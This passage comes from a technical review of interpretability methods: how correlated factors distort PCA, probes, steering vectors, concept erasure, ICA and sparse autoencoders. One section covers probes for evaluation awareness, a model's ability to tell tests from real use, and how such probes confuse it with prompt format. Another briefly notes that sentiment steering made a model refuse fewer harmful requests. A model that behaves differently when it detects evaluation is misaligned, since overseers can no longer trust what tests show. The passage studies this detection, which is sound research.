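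The rotation is worse when the factors have similar variances. If both have variance v and their correlation is ρ, the covariance matrix has v on its diagonal and ρv elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by (1, 1) gives v(1 + ρ)(1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives v(1 − ρ)(1, −1). These two directions are therefore the principal components for any nonzero ρ, and each lies 45 degrees from both factors. The size of the correlation affects only how much variance each component explains.

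The table shows the angle between the first component and the direction of the factor with the larger variance:

| Correlation | Variances 4 and 1 | Variances 1.21 and 1 | Equal variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4° | 23° | 45° |
| 0.3 | 11° | 36° | 45° |
| 0.6 | 19° | 40° | 45° |
| 0.9 | 25° | 42° | 45° |

Unlike the chance rotation between samples described earlier, this rotation does not shrink as the dataset grows.

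### Uncorrelated factors with overlapping directions

PCA can also mix uncorrelated factors if the network represents them along directions that aren't orthogonal. Suppose two uncorrelated factors have equal variances, and the network represents them along unit vectors u and v that are 60 degrees apart. The first principal component is then proportional to u + v, which is 30 degrees from each vector, and it explains 75% of the variance. The second is proportional to u − v.

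PCA cannot distinguish correlated factors with orthogonal directions from uncorrelated factors with non-orthogonal directions. For example, two factors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, represented along (1, 0) and (0, 1), give each coordinate a variance of 1 and the two coordinates a covariance of 0.5. Two uncorrelated factors with variance 1, represented along unit vectors at 15 and 75 degrees to the first axis, give the same variances and covariance, so PCA finds the same components.

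Labels can resolve the ambiguity. In a balanced dataset, the difference of means gives u and v correctly even though they overlap. Steering with a correct vector can still have side effects. Braun describes an overlap between gender and profession in word embeddings, where "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse". He also cites work in which steering a language model towards positive sentiment made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

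### Truth directions that reverse on negated statements

Research on truth directions provides the best-studied case of this error in real networks. A truth direction is supposed to separate the activations of true statements from those of false ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected simple statements about the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, then negated them by inserting "not". They measured how closely the truth of each statement correlated with the logarithm of the probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave it:

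| Statements | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| locations of cities | 0.85 | −0.63 |
| Spanish words | 0.95 | −0.89 |

The sign changes because France is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". If half the Spanish-word statements are true, a correlation of 0.95 means true statements average 1.9 standard deviations higher in log probability than false ones. A difference of means computed from these statements alone would include nearly the full effect of probability, assuming the network represents it.

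Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted a model that separates truth from a related property. They used residual stream activations at the last token of each statement, from layer 12 of an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. Their model is

activation ≈ topic mean + τg + τpq

Here τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation.

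The product τp is +1 whenever the statement is true once any "not" is removed. For example, "Paris is not in France" is false, but removing "not" makes it true, so τp is +1. In affirmative statements τ and τp are always equal, so their correlation is 1 and the difference of means is 2(g + q). In negated statements they always have opposite signs, so the correlation is −1 and the difference of means is 2(g − q). A dataset with only one kind of statement therefore cannot separate g from q, however large it is.

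Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from five topics and tested them on a sixth. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both affirmative and negated statements. The other direction's AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones, where it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral models.

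Their model also predicts how a direction learned from affirmative statements will behave on negated ones. The dot product of the two differences of means is

2(g + q)·2(g − q) = 4(|g|² − |q|²)

If q is longer than g, the result is negative and the affirmative direction gets negated statements backwards. If the lengths are equal, the two differences are orthogonal. If g is longer, the direction works on both kinds of statement, though less well on negated ones.

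Marks and Tegmark observed all three patterns in successive layers of LLaMA-2-13B. The directions separating true from false statements were opposite for affirmative and negated city statements in early layers, then orthogonal, and finally similar. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports the same progression for probes trained on simple affirmative facts. These probes were nearly perfect on affirmative facts from layer 4 onwards. On negated facts, their AUROC was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, and they worked well only in the middle layers. A property that reverses under negation probably dominates the early layers, and general truth becomes stronger later.

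The direction of separation also depends on model size. Statements such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but in the same direction in LLaMA-2-70B.

Including negated statements removes only the properties whose correlation with truth reverses under negation. Any property that correlates with truth in both affirmative and negated statements remains in g, so a direction that passes this test could still represent something other than truth.

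### Evaluation awareness confused with prompt format

A more recent case concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. Researchers often look for it by comparing activations on benchmark questions with those on ordinary user requests. But benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as four multiple-choice options, so a prompt's purpose and its format are almost perfectly correlated.

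Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two factors separately. She trained one logistic regression probe on the usual comparison and another on all four combinations of purpose and format. The activations came from the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as tests at layer 24:

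| Prompts | Usual comparison | All four combinations |
|---|---|---|
| benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| test prompts in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ordinary user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| user requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe classified prompts almost entirely by format. Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the user requests, so length was not the cause. Rewriting requests in a formal tone, without the benchmark format, had almost no effect.

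Logistic regression can often find the correct direction for a factor that is partly correlated with another. In the example with 100 texts, it could find the correct direction, (1, 0), because all four combinations of the factors occur. Devbunova's first training set contained only two combinations, so nothing in it showed which factor the probe should use.

An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), computed its probes as the difference in mean activations between testing and deployment contexts. It compared them with simple classifiers based on prompt length and special tokens. This comparison rules out some shortcuts, but the probes could still be detecting other differences in format.

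The second probe's success is weaker evidence that the model represents evaluation itself, because the conversational test prompts all came from one collection of dialogues and the conversational user requests from another. The probe could have learned to distinguish the collections, in which case the second training set replaced one correlated property with another.

### A reasoning repair confused with an answer label

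*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) examined a steering vector that seemed to repair faulty reasoning. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether one statement entailed or contradicted another. It missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test set because it almost always answered "entailment".

One study subtracted a model's mean activation on questions it got wrong from its mean on questions it got right. Nearly all the questions it got right were entailments and nearly all the others were contradictions, so the difference between the means also reflected the difference between the two answer labels.

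Adding the vector only on contradiction questions raised accuracy on those questions to 100%. The unsteered model answered 99.6% of 500 entailment questions correctly. Adding the vector on these questions lowered accuracy to 40.4%, and every error was a false answer of "contradiction". A vector from the first principal component lowered accuracy almost as much, to 44.2%.

Two further tests suggest that the vector changed the answer without improving the reasoning. Adding it only at the final answer token produced the full effect, while adding it only during the preceding reasoning produced none. Directly raising the score of the answer token "contradiction" gave the same benchmark results.

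The size of the damage is uncertain, however, because the paper's results are inconsistent. According to its text, no steering strength fixes the contradictions without harming entailments, but its table of strengths lists 100% accuracy on the whole benchmark for three weaker settings. The vector's sign is also puzzling, because successes minus failures should point towards entailment, yet adding the vector produced contradictions. The design makes clear that success and label are correlated, but the reported drop needs replication.

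### Skewed topics and biased examples

In both of those cases, the unwanted property was already in the data. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced one, which let them measure its effect. They used ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the examples into five topics. One dataset kept the natural mix of topics, and the other drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic. They computed each steering vector as the concept's mean activation minus the mean across concepts.

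With the skewed data, the steering vectors had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so 72% of their squared length lay along that direction. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Projecting the known topic direction out of the vectors raised it to 0.583. This is good evidence that topic caused the loss, since the vectors evidently still contained the concept.

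A direction computed from matched pairs can still mix two properties if both change within a pair. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), steering image generation along an age direction also changed the person's gender when the prompts for that direction contrasted "a young woman" with "an old man".

Random labelling errors are less harmful because they shorten the difference of means without changing its direction. If a share q of the labels in each of two equally large classes is wrong, the difference becomes (1 − 2q) times the true one. With 10% of labels wrong, it is 20% shorter.

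*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) reports experiments in which random corruption and mislabelling did not systematically change the steering vector's direction, but replacing examples with ones that showed a different behaviour did. Shortening the vector could make steering worse even when its direction was right.

### Unsupervised probes and prominent features

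Probes that use no labels can also find the wrong property, but correlation is not always the cause. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) includes a method that takes the first principal component of the differences between activations for two opposite answers. Truth contributes variance to these differences because the true answer varies from question to question. But as in the earlier example with answer letters, PCA returns whichever property contributes the most variance.

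Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, conclude that existing unsupervised methods seem to find the most prominent feature, which need not be knowledge. They also analyse contrast-consistent search, which looks for a probe whose outputs for two opposite answers behave like the probabilities of a statement and its negation. They prove that arbitrary features can satisfy this requirement, so satisfying it does not show that a probe has found truth.

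If a probe finds a prominent feature that is unrelated to truth, the mistake is relatively easy to detect, because the probe will perform at chance on labelled examples. The mistake is harder to detect if the feature is correlated with truth in the test data, because the probe will appear to work.

### Symptoms of correlated factors

The first check is to count how often each combination of factor values occurs, which shows whether the factors are correlated. If they are, several other signs show whether the correlation has affected the results. The middle column gives the values for the 100 texts:

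| Symptom | In the example | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| variance shares don't add up to 100% | 172% | averages with inconsistent weights |
| residuals don't average zero at one value of a factor | (−0.36, −1.2) for happy texts | averages with inconsistent weights |
| shares depend on the order of subtraction | 48.8% or 8.2% for emotion | averages with inconsistent weights |
| the overall difference of means disagrees with the differences at each value of the other factor | (2, 2.4) overall, (2, 0) within each language | an interaction, if those differences also disagree with each other |
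| two differences of means have a high cosine | 0.92 | directions that overlap in the network |
| a detector fails on rare combinations | all 20 wrong | rare combinations are harder for the network |
| steering changes a second property | language moves 60% of the way | directions that overlap in the network |

Held-out texts from the same dataset contain the same correlation, so high accuracy on them does not show that a direction tracks the label rather than a correlated factor. Accuracy on data with a different correlation is more informative. An AUROC near 0.5 on such data means that the direction no longer carries useful information about the label. An AUROC near 0, as with the early-layer truth probes, means that the direction reliably tracks a property whose relationship to the label has reversed.

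Most of these checks need labels for both factors. When nobody has labelled the second factor, or even thought of it, the analyst has to rely on tests with new data and on the side effects of steering. The skewed-topic experiment was unusual because the researchers knew which direction to look for.

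## Separating correlated factors

Correcting for a correlation between factors is easiest when the dataset has labels for both. With labels for only one factor, the analyst has to rely on the covariance of the activations. With no labels, success depends on assumptions about the factors or how the network represents them.

### Holding the other factor fixed

The earlier dataset of 100 texts had 40 happy English texts, 10 happy French, 10 sad English and 40 sad French. The true emotion shift was (2, 0), but the difference of means was (2, 2.4).

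Stratification compares happy and sad texts within each language, then averages the differences. The difference is (1, 2) − (−1, 2) = (2, 0) for the English texts and (1, −2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 0) for the French ones, so the average is the true shift. Reweighting gives the same result in one step by weighting each text in inverse proportion to the size of its cell, so that all four cells count equally, as in a balanced design. In this example, the same weights also make the covariance of the two coordinates zero. PCA then recovers the language and emotion directions, but only because they happen to be orthogonal.

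Joint regression fits both factors at once:

activation = μ + aα + bβ + residual

Here a and b are the same +1 and −1 labels for emotion and language as before, and the fit chooses the vectors α and β that minimise the squared residuals. If a and b have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the solution for α is

α = (A − ρB) / (1 − ρ²)

where A is the average of a times the activation, and B is the average of b times the activation. In the example these are (1, 1.2) and (0.6, 2), the two effects that plain averages gave. Regression therefore returns

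α = [(1, 1.2) − 0.6 × (0.6, 2)] / 0.64 = (0.64, 0) / 0.64 = (1, 0)

which is half the true shift, as it should be when a changes by 2. Regression also handles many factors at once, and continuous ones such as text length, for which separate strata would contain too few texts.

If the effect of one factor depends on the other, the average effect depends on how the analyst weights the strata. In the earlier example with topics, switching from English to French moved the second coordinate by 4 in sport texts and by 6 in cooking texts. Equal weights give 5, but weights of 90% for sport and 10% for cooking give 4.2. Both are valid averages, so it helps to report the difference within each stratum as well.

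These corrections need accurate labels for the nuisance factor. If 10% of the language labels are wrong at random, regression gives (1, 0.56). The correct result is (1, 0) and plain averages give (1, 1.2), so almost half of the bias remains. Labeling the nuisance factor with an automatic classifier that is 90% accurate can therefore leave much of the bias in place.

### The cost in sampling variance

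Removing the bias makes the estimate noisier because it relies heavily on the rare combinations. Suppose each activation also has independent noise of equal variance. The table compares the sampling variance of each estimate with that of the plain difference of means:

| Method | Estimate | Texts used | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain difference of means | (2, 2.4) | 100 | 1 |
| stratifying, reweighting or regression | (2, 0) | 100 | 1.56 |
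| discarding texts until each cell has 10 | (2, 0) | 40 | 2.5 |

A balanced dataset of 64 texts would give the same precision as stratifying these 100. Discarding texts is simple but wasteful.

For two factors with correlation ρ, the sampling variance of the regression estimate is larger than with uncorrelated factors by the variance inflation factor:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation | Variance inflation |
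|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 2.78 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 |

With more than two factors, ρ² becomes the share of one factor's variance that a regression on all the others can predict. At a correlation of 0.95, a dataset of 400 texts might have 195 in each common cell and 5 in each rare one. The estimate then depends mostly on the ten texts in the rare cells, and one odd example could change it considerably. Writing a few dozen more texts for the rare cells would help far more than adding thousands to the common ones.

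In a small dataset, the plain difference can have a smaller total error than the stratified one, despite its bias. Let T be the variance of the noise summed over all coordinates. With 100 texts, the expected squared error is 2.4² + 0.04T for the plain difference and 0.0625T for the stratified one, so the plain difference has the smaller expected error if T is above 256. With 1,000 texts in the same proportions, T would have to be above 2,560. However, the noise is spread over thousands of directions, most of which may hardly matter, while the bias lies entirely along the language direction and will make a steering vector change the language.

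### Empty cells and perfect correlation

Suppose the dataset contains no happy French texts. The analyst can still estimate the emotion effect from the English texts and the language effect from the sad ones. Adding both effects predicts the missing average:

(1, 2) + (−1, −2) − (−1, 2) = (1, −2)

This happens to be correct because the example is exactly additive. The three remaining cells would fit an additive model perfectly whatever the activations were, so they can't be used to test additivity. The assumption is risky, since in the experiment with months of the year the interaction contained the model's answer.

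If only happy English and sad French texts remain, emotion and language are perfectly correlated, and no statistical adjustment can separate their effects. The difference of means is (2, 4), and any division of it between the two factors fits equally well. The regression formula divides by zero, but software may still return an answer. A routine that picks the solution with the smallest total squared length would give half of the combined effect to each factor. To separate them, the analyst has to collect texts with other combinations of emotion and language. Adding negated statements supplied the missing combinations for truth directions.

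### Linear discriminants and whitening

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) needs labels for emotion but not for language. Its weights are C⁻¹s, where s is the difference between the class means and C is the covariance within each class.

LDA reduces the confusion with language because language varies among the happy texts and among the sad ones, so the method treats it as noise and gives it less weight. How far this helps depends on the other noise in the activations. For the 100 texts, with equal noise added to both coordinates, the angles from the true emotion direction are:

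| Noise variance per coordinate | Difference of means | LDA weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50° | 3° |
| 1 | 50° | 19° |
| 10 | 50° | 44° |

LDA keeps some weight on language because language helps to predict emotion in this dataset. Language helps more when the emotion coordinate is noisier, but it stops helping on texts where language and emotion are correlated differently.

LDA also cannot remove the bias from a steering vector. Its weights are for reading a concept. To get a direction for adding the concept, the analyst has to multiply the weights by C, which gives back s, the original difference of means, with its bias unchanged.

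Whitening usually means multiplying the centred activations by C^(−1/2), with C now computed over the whole dataset. A difference of means in the whitened space gives a detector proportional to LDA's. However, whitening does not make correlated factors orthogonal. In the 100 texts, the emotion and language directions start at right angles, but without noise, they have a cosine of −0.6 after whitening. For two factors that account for all the variance, the cosine after whitening is the negative of their correlation.

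### Erasing a concept with an oblique projection

Ordinary projection uses one direction both to measure how much to remove and to subtract it. An oblique projection uses one vector to measure and another to subtract. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method from 2023, does this using the covariance of the activations. For a concept with two values, it computes

h′ = h − s × [s·C⁻¹(h − μ)] / (s·C⁻¹s)

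where C is the covariance over the whole dataset. This is equivalent to whitening the activations, projecting out the whitened difference of means, and reversing the whitening.

LEACE makes the two class means equal, so no linear classifier can predict the label better than a constant guess under the usual training losses. It also changes the activations the least, in mean squared distance, of all linear maps with a constant offset that achieve this. For the 100 texts, the mean squared change is 2.44, compared with 3.95 for ordinary projection along s.

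The guarantee has a price when concepts are correlated. The table compares LEACE with an oblique projection that removes the true emotion direction and leaves language alone:

| Text | Original | After LEACE | Only the emotion direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| happy, English | (1, 2) | (0, 0.8) | (0, 2) |
| happy, French | (1, −2) | (0, −3.2) | (0, −2) |
| sad, English | (−1, 2) | (0, 3.2) | (0, 2) |
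| sad, French | (−1, −2) | (0, −0.8) | (0, −2) |

LEACE removes 36% of the language variance. It has to remove some because language alone predicts emotion correctly for 80% of these texts. The last column keeps language intact, so a linear classifier can still use language to guess emotion with 80% accuracy. No method can both keep all the language information and make emotion unpredictable in this dataset, so the analyst has to decide which of the two "removing emotion" means. To get the result in the last column, the analyst can reweight the data to balance it before applying LEACE.

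LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. After LEACE, happy texts have a second coordinate of 0.8 or −3.2 and sad texts have 3.2 or −0.8, so a nonlinear classifier could still identify every text's emotion.

Projecting a known nuisance direction out of a biased concept vector is simpler, and it worked for the steering vectors contaminated by topic. But it gives the correct direction only if the true concept direction is orthogonal to the nuisance direction. If the true emotion shift were (2, 1), the biased difference would be (2, 3.4), and projecting out the language direction would give (2, 0), which is 27 degrees from the true shift. Regression on both factors would still return the correct direction.

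### What can be recovered without labels

*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof et al., 2022) examines when a method that uses no labels is certain to recover the factors that generated the data. The paper calls factors identifiable if the method returns each one separately, though perhaps in a different order or on a different scale. The analysis assumes that the activations are a linear function of the factors. It also assumes that there are as many factors as dimensions, which would not be true under superposition.

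| Method | Condition on the factors | Condition on their directions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | uncorrelated, with unequal variances | orthogonal |
| Independent component analysis | independent, at most one of them Gaussian | none is a combination of the others |

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which the scores are as far from a normal (Gaussian) distribution as possible. This works because mixtures of independent factors are closer to Gaussian than the factors themselves. Excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian, is one measure of the difference. A factor that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has an excess kurtosis of −2, and an equal mixture of two such factors has −1. If all the factors are Gaussian, every mixture is Gaussian too, so ICA cannot separate them.

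ICA can therefore separate two independent factors represented 60 degrees apart, where PCA would return their sum and difference. But it cannot separate emotion from language in the 100 texts, because standard ICA returns components whose scores are uncorrelated, and emotion and language have a correlation of 0.6. If we choose the pair of components with the largest sum of squared kurtosis, we get a + b and a − b. The a + b component is zero for the rare combinations and a − b is zero for the common ones, so neither represents emotion or language.

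Leemann and colleagues separate correlated factors by using the network's gradients instead of the distribution of its activations. Their disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that each factor in an image controls different pixels, such as those of a bird's wings or its head. Under that assumption, the correct directions are those whose gradients involve separate pixels, however often the factors occur together. A more general version, independent mechanism analysis (IMA), allows factors to affect the same pixels as long as their gradients are orthogonal. It also requires the relative sizes of the gradients to change from image to image. Without that condition, it could not distinguish a left-right division of the sky from an upper-lower one.

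Both versions assume that the network responds only to changes that the factors can cause. Under this assumption, Leemann and colleagues prove that the factors are identifiable whatever their correlation.

The test used Shapes3D, a set of rendered images with six factors, resampled so that two factors were correlated. The DCI score, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely each discovered direction matches a single factor. Across four types of image autoencoder and three pairs of correlated factors, DMA scored highest in 11 of the 12 cases. PCA scored lower than the autoencoder's own coordinates in all 12, so applying it made the factors harder to separate.

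A classifier trained on the same images shows how the ranking depends on the correlation:

| Directions | Uncorrelated | Correlated | More correlated | Most correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the network's own coordinates | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

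ICA was by far the best method when the factors were uncorrelated, as the theory predicts, but its score fell by half when they were correlated. DMA was the most robust, but its lead over PCA in the two middle columns is only 0.02 to 0.035, about the size of the standard errors. Leemann and colleagues think the recovery at the strongest correlation happens because two factors have nearly merged into one, which makes the problem easier.

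The main difficulty for language models is the assumption about gradients. Tone and topic can affect any word, so text has no obvious equivalent of separate pixels. Leemann and colleagues suggest that IMA might apply beyond images, but all their experiments used images.

### Independent component analysis on language models

ICA had a poor reputation in interpretability, partly because standard software often failed on language-model activations. In *ICA Lens* (June 2026), Liu and Han made ICA practical for GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They collected a million residual stream activations per layer, scaled each to length 1, centred and whitened them, then searched for the rotation that made the scores least Gaussian.

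On unscaled activations from GPT-2, the algorithm met its usual stopping rule in only 2 of 12 layers. With scaling and a looser rule that required 95% of the components to converge, it succeeded in 10. For the other two, Liu and Han halved the number of components until the fit succeeded.

One study compared ICA with PCA by selecting the few components that best separated a labelled class, such as world news, and training a linear probe on them. ICA's results, averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, were consistently better than PCA's and about as good as those of public sparse autoencoders. This suggests that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to useful directions than variance.

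Annotators could also interpret most of the components. In a random sample of 150, they labeled 142 and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second annotator tested those 127 labels with new prompts and judged 121 fully supported and 6 partly supported. Without a matching sample of principal components, it is unclear how much of this success is specific to ICA.

ICA seems to favour narrow concepts, such as a single word or phrase. Liu and Han measured how many preceding tokens a component needs before it becomes active. Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Activations along a direction for one word or phrase are strongly non-Gaussian because they are near zero for most tokens and large for a few. Broad properties such as topic or mood may be harder for ICA to find.

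The experiments do not show that the factors in these models are independent. If two concepts usually occur together in the Pile, the text collection that Liu and Han used, ICA's scores must still be uncorrelated, so it may mix the concepts as it did with the 100 texts. Like PCA, ICA also returns at most d components.

### Sparse autoencoders and correlated features

Unlike PCA, a sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than the activations have dimensions, and the directions need not be orthogonal. It gives each direction a score called a latent. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping few latents active, often by penalising their size.

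Sparse autoencoders can separate correlated features if they have enough latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) generated activations from two features with orthogonal directions in 50 dimensions. An autoencoder with two latents learned both directions correctly, whether the features were positively or negatively correlated. Sparsity helps because some inputs contain only one of the features, and the sparsest way to reconstruct those inputs is to use that feature's own direction. As with stratification, the informative examples are those in which one factor occurs without the other.

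With only one latent, correlated features merged. Chanin and colleagues call this hedging, and a short calculation shows why it happens. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two features' directions, and suppose the latent is active exactly when the first feature is present. Its output is then a fixed vector, and the one with the smallest squared error is

f₁ + (p₁ − p₀) f₂

where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the second feature when the first is present and absent. This is the same bias as in the difference of means. It predicts the results well:

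| Second feature present with / without the first | Predicted share of f₂ | Result in the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 20% | 0 | latent learned f₁ alone |
| 20% / 0% | 0.2 | cosine with f₂ about a quarter of that with f₁ |
| 20% / 10% | 0.1 | some of f₂ mixed in |
| 10% / 20% | −0.1 | some of f₂ mixed in with a negative sign |

A stronger sparsity penalty prevented the mixing in the third case but not in the second or fourth.

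Autoencoders for language models probably have too few latents for all the features, so some hedging is likely. To measure it, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2b and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, they should move along the new latents' directions as the new latents come to represent those features. The old latents did move along these directions, and more than along random ones. The effect was largest in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer, but remained at 65,536.

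Adding more latents worsens a different error, absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that stays inactive on "short" because another latent represents that word. So neither a small nor a large autoencoder is safe when one feature implies another. Barez and colleagues also report that often fewer than half of the features recur when training starts from a different random seed. PCA, by contrast, gives the same components for the same data, apart from sign, unless variances are tied.

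### Mixtures of factor analysers

PCA describes the whole dataset with one mean and one set of directions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, published in February 2026, instead divide activation space into thousands of regions, each with its own mean and its own subspace. An activation in region k is

activation = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where μₖ is the region's centroid, the columns of Wₖ are its directions, and z holds the activation's position along them. This is a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), and each region has the familiar form of a mean, a part in a subspace and a residual. Factor analysis resembles PCA but allows each coordinate its own amount of noise. The fit determines only each region's subspace, not the individual directions within it.

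Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each fit used 100 million activations and ten directions per region. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as film genres, and others covered a single word, such as "National".

A mixture could help with correlated factors because a centroid does not depend on how many texts its region contains. If each of the four cells of the 100 texts had its own region, the difference between the happy English and sad English centroids would be exactly (2, 0). This is stratification without labels, but the analyst still has to work out which regions differ only in emotion. The regions must also be well separated, and they may not match the combinations of interest.

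In Gemma, steering by moving activations towards a centroid had about twice the median score of steering with sparse autoencoder features or differences of means. In Llama, the median score was about a third higher, except at one layer. But Shafran and colleagues tested each centroid on a description of its own region, and the other methods on concepts taken from the autoencoders, so some of the advantage may come from easier concepts.

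### A comparison on the same tasks

*MIB* (Mueller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether a method can locate a known variable inside a network. The benchmark runs the network on two inputs, copies the components that supposedly hold the variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as it should. For example, copying the "carry" digit from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

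Shafran and colleagues added MFA to the benchmark's published results. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | MFA | Single coordinates | Trained subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
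| Gemma-2-2B | answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The last column shows distributed alignment search, which uses the correct outputs to train a subspace for each variable. The other methods find their components without labels, but they all then use labels to select which components to copy.

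PCA scored higher than the sparse autoencoders in four of the eight rows, with its largest leads on answer position, the place of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they were public models trained on general text, whereas PCA was fitted to each task's training data. MFA, also fitted to the task data, scored higher than the autoencoders in every row and higher than PCA in seven.

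Continent, language and country are strongly correlated, since a place's country usually determines the other two. In Gemma, using only MFA's centroids left the scores for these variables within a point of the full model's. But the score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%, so this variable depends on variation within regions.

The trained subspace was best in six rows, and on answer position it led by 10 to 17 points. When the variable is known in advance, training on labels usually works better than searching through unlabelled components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods improved results substantially further on this part of the benchmark.

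## Testing whether a component matters to the network

All the decompositions so far describe how activations vary. The analyst has to look at later layers to find out whether the network uses that variation.

### Variance and use

Suppose the next step in a network is a single weighted sum of the activation, y = w·h. Let λⱼ be the variance along principal component vⱼ, and let cⱼ = w·vⱼ be the weight that the sum gives this component. Scores on different components are uncorrelated, so their contributions add up:

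variance of y = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

With two components, the result could be:

| Component | Variance | Weight | Contribution to the output's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| second | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The first component explains 99.9% of the variance of the activations but only 9% of the variance of the output. The stopping rules described earlier would all favour the first component, because none of them uses the weights.

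Later layers of a transformer are not linear, so the formula is only approximate there. It holds for small changes if the gradient, the vector of rates at which the output changes with each coordinate, replaces w.

### Simple features take up more variance

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested whether features that matter equally to the output also have equal variance. They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary digits. One output had to match a single input, which is easy. The other had to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is harder. The two features were independent, and the network computed both perfectly on held-out data.

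The network's output is just a weighted sum of the features in its last hidden layer, for both the easy and the hard feature. Yet the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to a later summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, separated entirely by the easy feature. With a tenth of the variance, the hard feature must have weights about 3.2 times as large to affect the output equally.

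Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The rest of the gap seems to arise because a network can compute a complex feature in many ways. It can work out whether a sum is odd through different intermediate steps, for example, and these steps also account for variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four inputs its own label and measured how much variance all the labels explained together. This closed the gap when the network had also learned the hard feature first, but not by itself.

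Similar differences appeared in transformers, where features the model had to output earlier accounted for more variance. Some combinations of architecture, training method and task reversed the pattern. These were small networks with artificial features, so the ten-to-one ratio may not apply to language models.

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that "bias" may be the wrong word, since the two features require different computations. But the consequences for an analyst are the same whatever the term. When they compared networks' activations, those of a network trained on both features were very similar to those of a network trained on the easy feature alone.

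### Waves without oscillation

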